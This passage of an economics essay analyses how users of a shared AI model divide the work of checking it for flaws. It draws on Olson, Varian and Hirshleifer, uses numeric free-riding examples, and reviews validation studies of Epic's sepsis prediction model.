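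The number of flaws found is also a shaky guide to the losses avoided. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Testers who use a product as its customers do will tend to meet the common flaws first, so the value of each further hour of testing should fall faster than the number of flaws it finds. That would make e smaller and the shortfall milder. Bounty rewards suggest the opposite, since Maillart and colleagues found that later bugs earned more on average. But companies may pay more for late bugs because they are harder to find, not because they do more harm.

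The curve is hardest to measure where it matters most, around the point where the large user stops. If the $10 million came from forty equally costly flaws, checkers would have found about thirty-nine of them by hour 1,844. The choice between stopping there and continuing to 2,303 hours would then concern one undiscovered flaw.

A search that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is left to find. Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains that this method fails for fuzzing because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the two searches are not independent. *STADS* (2018) describes deciding when to end a fuzzing run as mostly a matter of judgement, which takes experience and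 guesswork. Microsoft gives the example of a manager who asks why they should approve another $2 million of fuzzing, and says that "because we assumed it was a power law" is not a good enough answer.

Li and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the tester checks it. With a perfect judge of what counts as a failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10 per cent. The method would let a user stop at a chosen level of risk without knowing the shape of the curve, but not at the point where the next hour of testing costs more than it saves. It also doesn't account for the cost of each failure. As Li and colleagues note, if a failure too rare to show up in tests could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit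 on the expected cost of unseen failures.

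## Whether free-riding by small users lowers the total amount of checking

The sixty small users contribute nothing, and 458 worthwhile hours of checking go undone. Whether their free-riding causes this gap depends on what they would do instead. If they volunteered some hours of their own, the total would stay at 1,844 hours. If they helped pay for the hours that the dominant user now skips, the gap could close. Adding more small users doesn't reduce the amount of checking, but it raises the amount that would be best.

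### What happens when small users volunteer

The simplest case leaves out income effects, which are changes in how much checking a user wants because it has become richer or poorer. In Varian's model, the total depends only on the user with the highest benefit-cost ratio, which is a user's stake divided by what an hour of checking costs it. Here that is the dominant user, which wants 1,844 hours and does not care who supplies them. If the others supply z hours, it buys

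$$x = 1{,}844 - z,$$

or nothing if z is more than 1,844.

Suppose the small users nevertheless volunteer 500 hours between them, at a cost of about $1,667 each. The dominant user cuts its own checking from 1,844 hours to 1,344, so the total stays the same and each small user still expects to lose $2,500 from the remaining flaws. The only result is that the small users have spent $100,000 and the dominant user has saved the same amount. Economists call it crowding out when one user's checking causes another to do less. Here it is complete, because the dominant user does one hour less for every hour the small users volunteer.

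A larger gift from the small users doesn't help much. Their first 1,844 hours only replace the dominant user's work. To bring the total up to the optimum of 2,303 hours, they would have to pay for every hour, about $460,500, and the last 458 hours would save them only $90,000.

Small users could raise the total by helping to pay for further hours. If they paid $120 towards each hour after the 1,844th, the dominant user's price for its next hour would fall from $200 to $80, whereas a volunteered hour leaves that price at $200. The 2,303rd hour is still worth $80 to the dominant user, so it would keep buying until it reached the optimum. This is Olson's rule for sharing costs, but getting sixty users to agree to it is a separate problem.

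So free-riding costs the group nothing if the free-riders would otherwise donate hours, but $58,400 if they would otherwise share the cost of the missing hours. Having users decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones have done, does not help either, since Varian shows that reliability is never higher that way than when they all decide at once.

The dominant user can cut back only if it knows about the volunteers. If it bought its 1,844 hours without knowing about the other 500, the total would be 2,344, slightly above the optimum. The small users would have paid $100,000 to save about $95,000, while the dominant user would have gained about $63,000 without paying anything extra. But the dominant user would probably be surprised only once. If it later thought volunteers were equally likely to supply 500 hours or none, it would buy about 1,654 hours. The total would then average 1,904,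 only 60 more than without volunteers, even though they gave 250 hours on average.

### What happens when more small users join

Suppose another hundred small users adopt the model, each with $100,000 at stake. This adds $10 million to the total stake and raises the optimum to 2,649 hours, but the dominant user still buys 1,844. The table also shows a group with no small users and one with 960.

| Small users | Total stake | Hours bought | Best hours for the group | Net waste | Group's net gain from checking |
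|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 million | 1,844 | 1,844 | $0 | $3.53 million |
| 60 | $10 million | 1,844 | 2,303 | $58,400 | $9.38 million |
| 160 | $20 million | 1,844 | 2,649 | $239,000 | $19.13 million |
| 960 | $100 million | 1,844 | 3,454 | $2.08 million | $97.13 million |

The shortfall grows as small users join because the dominant user ignores the growing benefit to them. The last hour of checking it buys is worth $500 to the group when there are 60 small users and $5,000 when there are 960. But the newcomers make no one worse off. The dominant user spends the same amount as before, the first 60 small users have the same protection, and each newcomer's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $2,500 without it paying anything.

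Olson claimed that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good and are less likely to get any of it. In the table, larger groups do fall further short, but they are no less likely to get some checking. His summary, that larger groups do less to further their common interests, is misleading here because the group's net gain rises in every row. The summary holds when a fixed total stake is divided among more people, but not when new users add their own stakes.

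Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, traced the disagreement to whether a good costs more when more people share it. In one of their examples, the members of a university department must share all computer terminals. If half the members want to work at once, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. A professor who buys one terminal for $500 improves her own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. To buy it, she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one. Olson's argument is correct for goods like this, but Oliver and Marwell think few collective goods are like this, and published findings about a shared model don't cost more when more people use them.

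Oliver and Marwell add that a larger group is more likely to include someone with the need and the money to pay for a shared good. They imagine that one computer user in a hundred has both the need and the grant money to connect a whole university to BITNET, an early academic network. The chance that a site has such a person is about 10 per cent with ten users and about 60 per cent with a hundred, and it is almost certain with a thousand. Similarly, a model with more customers is more likely to have one with a very large stake. If a newcomer with $8 million at stake joined the original sixty-one users, it would buy 2,191 hours and the old dominant user would stop paying. The shortfall would narrow from 458 hours to about 405 even though the group had grown.

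This advantage can also help cover start-up costs that no single user would pay. Oliver and Marwell consider a $125 software package for users who would give $5 on average. If every user would give $5, the package takes twenty-five contributors whatever the size of the group. When willingness to pay is uneven, with a few people prepared to give much more, it takes fifteen contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000. The number falls because a larger group has more members willing to give large amounts, though someone still has to bring those contributors together.

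*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people. Large groups provided the shared good much as small groups did, even though one person's contribution hardly mattered in them. People in a laboratory may contribute for reasons that a company's purchasing department would not accept, so the results are better evidence about individual users than about firms.

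Newcomers can harm existing users by taking something away from them. A developer might have to spread the same engineers over more kinds of customer, and so repair fewer of the flaws that matter to each. Suppose the hundred newcomers halve the share of the remaining loss that an hour of checking removes, from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The dominant user would then buy 2,996 hours, spending $230,000 more than before, and its remaining expected loss would double to $200,000. Total checking would rise even though protection had fallen, so the number of hours can be a poor guide to how well a group is doing.

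### Checking that gets dearer the more one user does

The examples so far assume that every hour costs $200. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) studied groups that compete for a prize, where each additional unit of effort costs a member more than the last. They found that if this cost rises at least in proportion to the effort already made, larger groups are more likely to win, even when the members have to divide the prize.

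Esteban and Ray distinguish between contributing money and contributing time. If a firm could borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, each extra dollar would cost it the same. Each extra hour is harder to give up, because it leaves less time for everything else. A bank that hires outside testers is close to the first case, and a programmer who tests a model between other jobs is close to the second.

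Suppose the cost of each user's next hour of checking rises in proportion to the hours it has already done, from near zero to $200 at 1,844 hours. All sixty-one users would then do some checking, about 885 hours by the dominant user and 22 by each small user, for a total of about 2,210. Everyone would contribute in proportion to its stake, so the small would no longer exploit the great. The total would still fall well short of the group's optimum, which would now be about 3,970 hours because spreading the work evenly over sixty-one users would make it very cheap. Another hundred small users would raise the total to about 2,500.

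The weak point in this version is the assumption that the first hour of checking is almost no burden. That is plausible for someone who runs into a mistake during ordinary work and reports it, as many users of Claude Code did, but not for a systematic test, which takes time and money to set up. Small users are therefore more likely to add to the total by reporting what they happen to notice than by paying for tests.

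### How income effects change the result

Olson knew that his simple version went too far in making the largest member pay for everything. In a footnote he credited Zeckhauser with showing him the importance of income effects. A member that has spent a lot on the collective good has less money left for everything else, so it becomes more reluctant to spend another dollar. Members that get the good for free are better off and may spend some of that gain on more of the good. Both effects shift part of the cost from the largest member to the others.

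In a small example, three users have incomes of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. Each divides its income between private spending, x, and checking. Their total spending on checking is G, and each user's satisfaction is x times G. Moving a dollar from private spending to checking raises a user's satisfaction in proportion to x and lowers it in proportion to G, so a user keeps contributing until x equals G. A user whose income is below G contributes nothing.

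If the middle and richest users both contribute, each one's private spending equals G. These three equal amounts add up to the two users' combined income of 5, so G is 5/3. The poorest user's income is 1, which is less than 5/3, so it free-rides. The optimal G is 3, half of the group's income, because the group does best when the users' total private spending equals G.

| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total |
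|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Spending on checking, by choice | 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Spending if the poorest must pay 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 11/6 |

The richest user would buy 3/2 units of checking if it were alone. When the middle user adds 1/3 of a unit, the richest buys only 1/6 of a unit less, so the total rises to 5/3. The richest user still pays four fifths of the cost, though it has three fifths of the two contributors' combined income.

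Forcing the poorest user to pay 1/2 raises total checking by only 1/6, because the other two each cut their spending by 1/6. The poorest gives up half of its private spending and gets a tenth more checking. Its free-riding lowers the total in this example, but accounts for only an eighth of the gap between 5/3 and 3. Most of the shortfall comes from the two users who pay, since each ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

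Income effects also matter for Olson's claim about group size. If every user has an income of 1 and the same tastes, n users together spend n/(n + 1) on checking. One user spends 1/2, ten spend 10/11, and a thousand spend just under 1. As the group grows, each member gives less and the total rises, but it stays below 1. The optimal total is n/2, or 5 for ten users and 500 for a thousand.

### When moving income between users changes nothing

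Peter Warr showed in 1983 that redistributing income among people who contribute to a collective good does not change how much of it they provide, a result economists call neutrality. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. What a contributor has to work with is its own income, w, plus what the others contribute, because it can spend its income as it likes and take the others' contributions as a gift. If richer people want more of the good, each total G corresponds to one level of these resources, φ(G), for each contributor. Adding this up over all m contributors gives

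$$\sum_i w_i + (m-1)\,G = \sum_i \varphi_i(G).$$

Only the sum of the contributors' incomes appears in the equation, so moving money between them cannot change G. In the example, φ(G) is 2G, so the equation becomes 5 + G = 4G, which again gives G = 5/3. If the richest user gave 0.2 to the middle one, the middle user would spend 0.2 more on checking and the richest would spend 0.2 less.

Neutrality holds only if the money moves between contributors and everyone who contributed before still does afterwards. If the middle user, which had been contributing 1/3, gave 1/2 to the richest, it would stop contributing. The richest would then pay for all the checking, and the total would rise from 5/3 to 7/4. Moving money to contributors from a user that contributes nothing also changes the total, because it raises the contributors' combined income. The forced payment by the poorest had an effect for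 the same reason. To the other two users, 1/2 spent on checking was as good as 1/2 in cash, and they used a third of it to increase the total.

Faias and colleagues report a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler that gifts from non-contributors to contributors can leave everyone better off if there are enough non-contributors. With the same tastes as before, suppose one user has an income of 10 and twenty others have 1 each. The rich user spends 5 on checking and the others spend nothing. If each of the twenty gives the rich user 0.1, the rich user spends 6. Each small user's satisfaction rises from 5 to 5.4, and the rich user's from 25 to 36. But no small user gains by giving 0.1 alone, so the arrangement faces the free-rider problem it is meant to relieve.

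Income effects spread the checking less widely among many potential contributors than the three-user example suggests. Faias and colleagues cite James Andreoni's finding that in a large population only the richest contribute. A popular AI model has far more than three users, so one or a few of them may still do all the checking even if income effects are strong.

Neutrality also assumes that users know each other's incomes. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2014) found that when people know only their own incomes, a government's contribution to the good could displace exactly as much private spending as it added, or less, or more. In the last case, the government pays for its contribution with a proportional income tax, which evens out people's incomes by taking more in good years than in bad ones. If people increase their contributions steeply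 in good years, this reduces what they give on average, and the reduction can be larger than the government's contribution.

### Why income effects are weak for firms

A company that checks a model to avoid losses compares the cost of the next hour with the loss it prevents. When volunteers save the dominant user $100,000, its 1,845th hour of checking still costs $200 and still prevents slightly less than $200 in losses, so it has no reason to spend any of the savings on checking. Varian takes the same view of computer systems, treating income effects as a secondary concern. He contrasts computer systems with military alliances, in which richer and poorer countries may carry different shares of the burden.

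The three-user example makes income effects look large because it assumes that each user wants to spend half of any extra resources on checking. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but doesn't describe a bank well. Income effects should matter more for people who pay out of their own pockets, and for charities and public bodies whose spending depends on their resources.

A fixed budget has a stronger effect. Suppose the dominant user is a hospital that can spend only $200,000 on checking, enough for 1,000 hours, although it would gain from buying 1,844. Another hour would save it about $1,080, but its budget is spent. If the small users voluntarily spend $100,000 on another 500 hours, the hospital has no reason to cut back, since the total of 1,500 hours is still below what it wants. The small users' combined expected loss then falls by about $513,000.

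In this case, free-riding by small users does lower the total amount of checking, by one hour for each hour they don't contribute. But the first volunteered hour would cost $200 and save the user who paid for it only about $27, so no small user would volunteer alone. Even if they agreed to volunteer together, the hospital's managers might hear about the volunteered hours and cut the testing budget.

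## When one user's checks cannot stand in for another's

An hour of checking is often worth more to some users than to others, depending on who does it and what they check. A bank that tests a model on English mortgage letters learns little about the advice the same model gives on goat vaccines in Swahili. The examples so far assumed that every hour was worth the same to everyone, which is why the small users' volunteered hours could only replace the dominant user's.

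### Three ways in which effort can combine

Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a collective good can be the sum of what people contribute, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Varian explains the three cases with city walls. In the total effort case, a city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' total work. In the weakest link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

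Total effort describes the case where several firms each run a different part of one large test for invented citations. If one firm tests for 100 hours and another for 50, together they find as much as either would alone in 150 hours. The user with the highest benefit-cost ratio sets the total amount of testing, as the dominant user has done up to now.

Keeping test questions secret is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose all sixty-one users hold a copy of a secret test, and each must spend time protecting it. One leak would spoil the test for everyone, so nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful holder. Varian finds a range of stable outcomes in this case, from no care at all up to the level that the user with the lowest benefit-cost ratio would choose. He thinks the top of that range is likely, because everyone prefers it.

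With the stakes and the curve from the main example, even the top of the range is zero. No small user would pay for even one hour, which makes the dominant user's checking useless. The best amount for the group would be about 247 hours from every user, and each would choose that amount without prompting if the $10 million were divided evenly. Inequality leads to most of the checking being done when hours add up, but it can prevent all of it in the weakest-link case. Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods tend to fall less far short of the optimum than ordinary ones. That is right for users who are alike, but much less reliable for users as unequal as these.

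Varian shows that, when users differ only in how hard they find it to make an effort, adding users makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up, but less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds checking easy, which helps in the first case, and someone who finds it very hard, which hurts in the second.

AI developers may themselves be partly in a weakest-link position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and predicts that developers will take too little care because their competitors would bear most of the cost. The position is only partly weakest-link because a careful developer still removes one possible source of disaster when another is careless. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker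 link" and "better shot", with Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot cases as the extremes.

The best shot case fits a search for one decisive flaw, such as a single prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards. If several teams search separately and try the same obvious ideas first, only the team that gets furthest adds anything. The user with the highest benefit-cost ratio need not be the one who contributes, although Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort and says that only that user will. If the user with $1 million at stake has already bought the 1,151 hours it would buy on its own, the dominant user can no longer top up the total with another 693. It would have to do all 1,844 hours itself, which would cost $369,000 and cut its expected loss by only $300,000. It therefore does nothing, and a user a quarter of its size pays for everything. The group is left with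 10 per cent of its expected loss instead of 2.5 per cent.

This may be one reason Hirshleifer, unlike Varian, found that best-shot goods are more underprovided than ordinary ones. Laboratory subjects in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, behaved as the theory predicts, free-riding least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case.

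The "weighted total effort" model in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a paper on investment in computer security, fits the bank and the goats better than any of the three cases. It allows one user's hours to be worth a lot to some people and nothing to others. Each user's effort counts towards another's protection with a weight that depends on the pair. The weight is one if their hours are interchangeable and zero if their hours are irrelevant to each other. For a shared AI model, the weight depends mostly on which of the model's flaws affect both users.

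### Who faces which flaws

Some flaws affect every user of a model. Flattery and invented citations are examples, and the earlier calculations apply to them unchanged.

Other flaws affect only one user, such as when a bank's letter template contains a clause that the model always misreads. The bank pays for the whole search and gets the whole benefit, so its fraction F in Olson's rule is one, and the number of hours it chooses is also best for the group. If the template puts $300,000 at stake, the bank buys about 549 hours, and nobody else has a reason to want more. If it puts $50,000 at stake, the bank buys none, which is also best for the group because the first hour would save $100 and cost $200.

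A flaw that nobody looks for is therefore not always evidence of a collective-good failure. The bank may still check too little because it underestimates its stake or because its customers bear part of the loss, but both problems would be just as bad if the bank were the model's only user.

The remaining flaws affect some small users but not the large one. Sixty rural clinics may all depend on a model's knowledge of snakebites, while the big city hospital that does most of the testing never asks it about snakebites. Each clinic gains from the others' checks, so the checks are a collective good, but one without a dominant user.

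### The flaws that the large user never meets

Suppose that half of each small user's $100,000 stake comes from flaws that the dominant user never encounters. The sixty small users then have $3 million at stake in those flaws and another $3 million in flaws that all sixty-one users face. The dominant user's entire $4 million stake is in the shared flaws. Suppose also that searching for one kind of flaw doesn't turn up the other, and that each search follows the same curve as before.

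| Flaws faced by | Total stake | Hours bought | Best hours | Net waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixty-one users | $7 million | 1,844 | 2,124 | $19,000 |
| The sixty small users only | $3 million | 0 | 1,701 | $2.56 million |

The dominant user still buys 1,844 hours. This is now closer to the best amount for the flaws everyone faces, because the small users have less at stake in them. The waste on those flaws falls from $58,400 to about $19,000.

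Nobody checks for the other flaws. The first hour of checking would save the sixty small users $6,000 in total, but the user that paid $200 for it would save only $100. The best amount of checking for the group is 1,701 hours, which would cost about $340,000 and prevent $2.9 million in losses. If the small users split that cost evenly, each would pay about $5,700 to cut its expected loss by about $48,300.

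Free-riding among small users does harm in this case. When they volunteer to look for flaws that everyone faces, the dominant user cuts back by as much as they add (crowding out), so the group loses nothing if they don't volunteer. Here, no one else makes up for the checking they leave undone. Strictly, this isn't free-riding, because there are no results to use. But small users hold back for the same reason that free-riders do, which is that whoever does the checking gets only a sixtieth of the benefit.

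Olson's phrase "exploitation of the great by the small" doesn't describe these flaws, because large users have no stake in them and small users mostly harm one another.

### How much depends on the invented numbers

The $2.56 million is a result of choices about the example, and some of them matter a great deal.

The most important factor is how widely each flaw is shared. In the table, each small user still has $50,000 at stake, but the sixty small users are divided into separate sets, each with its own flaws.

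| Who shares the flaws | Best hours in total | Hours bought | Net waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of sixty users | 1,701 | 0 | $2.56 million |
| Six sets of ten users | 4,828 | 0 | $1.43 million |
| Thirty pairs | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Nobody checks in any of the three rows, and the users expect to lose the same $3 million in each. In the last row they are right not to check, because an hour of checking costs $200 and would save two users with $50,000 each at most $200 together. So the size of the loss from neglected flaws does not show how much of it a better arrangement could prevent.

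Waste is smaller when the stakes are concentrated in fewer users. If three medium-sized users each had $1 million of the $3 million at stake, one of them would buy 1,151 hours of checking and the waste would be only about $90,000. That is still more than the waste on flaws that everyone faces, but the harm is greatest where many users share a flaw and none has more than $100,000 at stake.

The half-and-half split matters less than it seems. The waste on flaws that only small users meet equals the waste on flaws that everyone meets when the small users have about $244,000 at stake in their own flaws, or about $4,100 each. So if more than about 4 per cent of a small user's stake lies in flaws that the dominant user doesn't meet, those flaws are the larger problem.

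The two searches may also overlap. Suppose an hour of the dominant user's checking counts half as much against the small users' own flaws as an hour aimed at them. Its 1,844 hours would then cut the $3 million expected loss to about $474,000 without anyone intending it. The remaining waste would be about $219,000, still more than ten times the waste on the flaws that everyone faces. If each hour counted only a tenth as much, about $2.1 million of the expected loss would remain.

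The exponential curve also exaggerates the contrast, because under it a small user buys nothing. On the power curve with e equal to 1, scaled as before, one small user would buy about twelve hours. The waste would be about $430,000 on the small users' own flaws and about $42,000 on everyone's, a ratio of ten to one instead of more than a hundred to one. The ranking holds under all of these changes except dividing the flaws so finely that only pairs of users share them, or putting less than about 4 per cent of each small user's stake into these flaws. Nobody seems to have counted how many real flaws are shared widely but only among small users.

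### A sepsis alarm that worked better in some hospitals than in others

The best-documented example of a model whose performance depended on who used it is a sepsis warning model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. It monitors patients' records and warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

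Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model has 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the setting Michigan used, the alarm caught a third of the sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers called this the first independent validation, so hospitals had used the model for about three years before anyone outside the company published one.

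Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Differing definitions are a second reason one organisation's checks may not serve another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found the same problem with a different model, which performed substantially better or worse depending on the definition.

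*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) measured the model's performance in the same way at nine hospitals in one network, so differences in definition cannot explain the variation between them. It used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's figures from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had sepsis in about 12 per cent of encounters, and the two with the highest had it in 4 to 5 per cent.

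The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other conditions. The pattern is loose, since one hospital with an 8 per cent sepsis rate scored 0.70. But the hospitals where the model did worst would have learned little about their own risk from a test at one of the hospitals where it did best, although all nine belonged to the same network and ran the same model.

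The hospital with the lowest score was the largest, with about 234,000 encounters, so this case supports the claim that checks don't transfer but not the claim that small users are left with the flaws. Two county emergency departments in Houston are a better example of the second claim. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, followed 145,885 visits there in 2023, mostly by Hispanic and Black patients from poorer households. The alarm caught 550 of 3,730 sepsis cases within its recommended six-hour window, or 14.7 per cent. Ostermayer and colleagues think the patients probably differed from those Epic built the model on, and that this contributed to the result. However, they had no comparison hospital, their time window makes the figure hard to compare with Michigan's, and a system with that many visits a year isn't a small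 user.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It addressed earlier criticisms of the method, which applied to every hospital, and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. It still raised 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that followed within twelve hours. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alarms.

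The study cannot show how the new version performs without tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The University of Michigan's hospital sees almost that many in four months. A hospital with 5,000 a year would need seven years of records, so the recommendation makes it hard for small hospitals to start. Ten such hospitals with similar patients could collect enough in under nine months by pooling their records, but they would first have to find each other and establish that their patients were similar.

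## When the largest user is not the one who pays

In the example with sixty-one users, the dominant user pays for everything because it has forty times as much at stake as anyone else, and an hour of checking costs every user $200. Olson's "great" member is great only in the size of its stake. But a user can also be great because it cares more about each dollar it spends on checking, or because it checks better than the others, and these advantages may belong to different users. In most of the examples, users also choose at the same time. A dominant user that can commit first may be able to leave the next largest user to pay.

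### Income, interest and skill

The three users in the earlier example have incomes of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, which they divide between private spending, x, and checking. When they had the same tastes and were equally good at checking, the poorest paid nothing and the richest paid four fifths of the cost.

Now let them differ. Write α for the strength of a user's interest in checking, so that its satisfaction is x times G to the power α, where G is the group's total checking. Write a for the amount of checking that the user gets from a dollar. Moving a dollar from private spending to checking lowers its satisfaction by a fraction 1/x and raises it by a fraction αa/G. The user therefore contributes until

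$$x=\frac{G}{\alpha a}.$$

A user with income w contributes only if αaw is greater than G. Income, interest and skill are multiplied, so a user with plenty of one and little of another may contribute nothing.

| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Checking the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Spending if interest and skill are equal | 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Spending if the poorest cares most | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 3/5 |
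| Spending if the poorest is most skilled | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/9 |

When the poorest user cares most, α is 1 for the poorest user, 1/3 for the middle one and 1/6 for the richest. When the poorest user is most skilled, a takes these values instead. In both cases the richest user pays nothing, and the group gets about a third as much checking as before because the two users with five sixths of the money care little or check badly.

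One example of unequal interest could be a large retailer that uses a model to tidy its slides and a small legal charity whose clients act on what the same model tells them.

### A small user that checks cheaply

Income effects are weak for firms, but differences in stake and skill can also shift the checking to a smaller user, through Varian's benefit-cost ratio. The dominant user has $4 million at stake and pays $200 per hour of checking, a ratio of 20,000. Suppose another user has only $1 million at stake but has a specialist team that can do the work of an ordinary hour for $40. Its ratio is 25,000, so it buys all the checking, 1,956 hours for about $78,000, and the dominant user free-rides.

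Skill has to make up for the whole difference in stakes, though. A user with $100,000 at stake would overtake the dominant user only if it could do an ordinary hour's checking for less than $5. A testing company that doesn't use the model has no stake, so it won't check for free however skilled it is.

Varian points out that when the user with the highest benefit-cost ratio has high costs, that user does all the work even though someone else could do it more cheaply. Suppose one of the sixty small users can do an hour's work for $40. Its benefit-cost ratio is 2,500, which is below the dominant user's, so the dominant user still buys 1,844 hours at $200 each. Ideally, the small user would do 3,107 hours, which would cost about $124,000 and cut the group's expected loss to $20,000. The group wastes about $475,000 by not doing this, compared with $58,400 when everyone's costs were equal. About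 $295,000 of the waste is the extra cost of having the dominant user do the 1,844 hours instead of the small user.

The obvious remedy is for the dominant user to hire the small one to test the model. At $150 an hour, the dominant user would buy 1,988 hours of testing, more than it buys now, and the small user would make a profit. This fails when nobody can hire the people with the right skills. Ward nurses, for example, would spot a wrong dose at once but have no time to test a model for a bank.

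Skill can even harm the user that has it. Suppose a 62nd user joins with $3.5 million at stake and the usual cost of $200 an hour. It free-rides on the dominant user and expects to lose $87,500. Better tools that it gets for free then halve its cost to $100. Its ratio of stake to hourly cost rises to 35,000, so it becomes the one that pays. It buys 2,124 hours, and its checking costs and remaining expected loss total about $262,000, which is $175,000 more than it expected to lose before.

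If the dominant user did not know about the tools, it would keep buying 1,844 hours. The newcomer would add 280 and come out about $9,500 ahead. So a firm has a reason to hide its skill at testing, or to avoid developing that skill if it can't hide it.

### Checking for private reasons

A firm may also benefit privately from its own checking. Its staff learn which tasks to keep away from the model, its regulator sees that it takes care, and it hears about flaws before its rivals do. These benefits lower the real cost of an hour of checking.

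One more hour on top of the dominant user's 1,844 saves a small user only $5. A small user with a private benefit of $100 an hour would therefore still free-ride. To stop free-riding, it would need a private benefit of more than $195 an hour, nearly the whole cost.

Some checking is worth doing whatever others have done, such as a company's tests of a model it is about to put in front of customers. Suppose each of the sixty small users does twenty hours of such checking, and the results help everyone. Together they supply 1,200 hours, and the dominant user cuts its own checking to 644. The total is still 1,844 hours, but the small users now do about two thirds of the work. If each of them did more than about thirty-one hours, the dominant user would stop checking and free-ride on their work, and the total would start to rise.

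The dominant user cuts back less if it has private reasons of its own, because it can't get those benefits from other people's hours.

A firm's private motive for checking a model affects how readily it shares the results. A firm that checks for its reputation will tend to publish because it wants people to know about the check, while a firm that checks to get ahead of its rivals will tend to delay publication.

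Reputation can also reverse crowding out. Romano and Yildirim (2003), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, describe two business leaders who give to a good cause mainly to look more generous than each other. In their formula, each extra dollar one gives leads the other to give fifty cents more. Checking would work like this only if customers noticed who had done more of it, but few know whether their bank tests its chatbot at all.

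### What happens when the dominant user goes first

If every hour again costs $200 and the two large users choose at the same time, the dominant user buys 1,844 hours and the newcomer, with $3.5 million at stake, buys none. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian (1990) asks what happens if one user can fix its contribution before the other chooses.

The newcomer would buy 1,778 hours if it were alone. If the dominant user buys fewer than that first, the newcomer tops up the total to 1,778. The dominant user's first 1,778 hours therefore cost it $200 each and gain it nothing, because the newcomer would have bought them anyway. Only hours beyond 1,778 add to the total, so the dominant user's only sensible choices are to buy nothing or to buy all 1,844.

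If the dominant user buys nothing, the newcomer buys 1,778 hours and the dominant user expects to lose about $114,000. If the dominant user buys 1,844 hours, it pays $369,000 and still expects to lose $100,000, for a total of $469,000. It therefore commits to buying nothing, which saves it about $355,000.

Total checking falls by only 67 hours, but the newcomer's combined checking costs and remaining loss rise from $87,500 to about $456,000. Each small user expects to lose about $360 more than before, and the group as a whole is about $35,000 worse off.

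The choice depends on the size of the next largest stake. With v₁ for the dominant user's stake and v₂ for the other's, going first and buying nothing pays when

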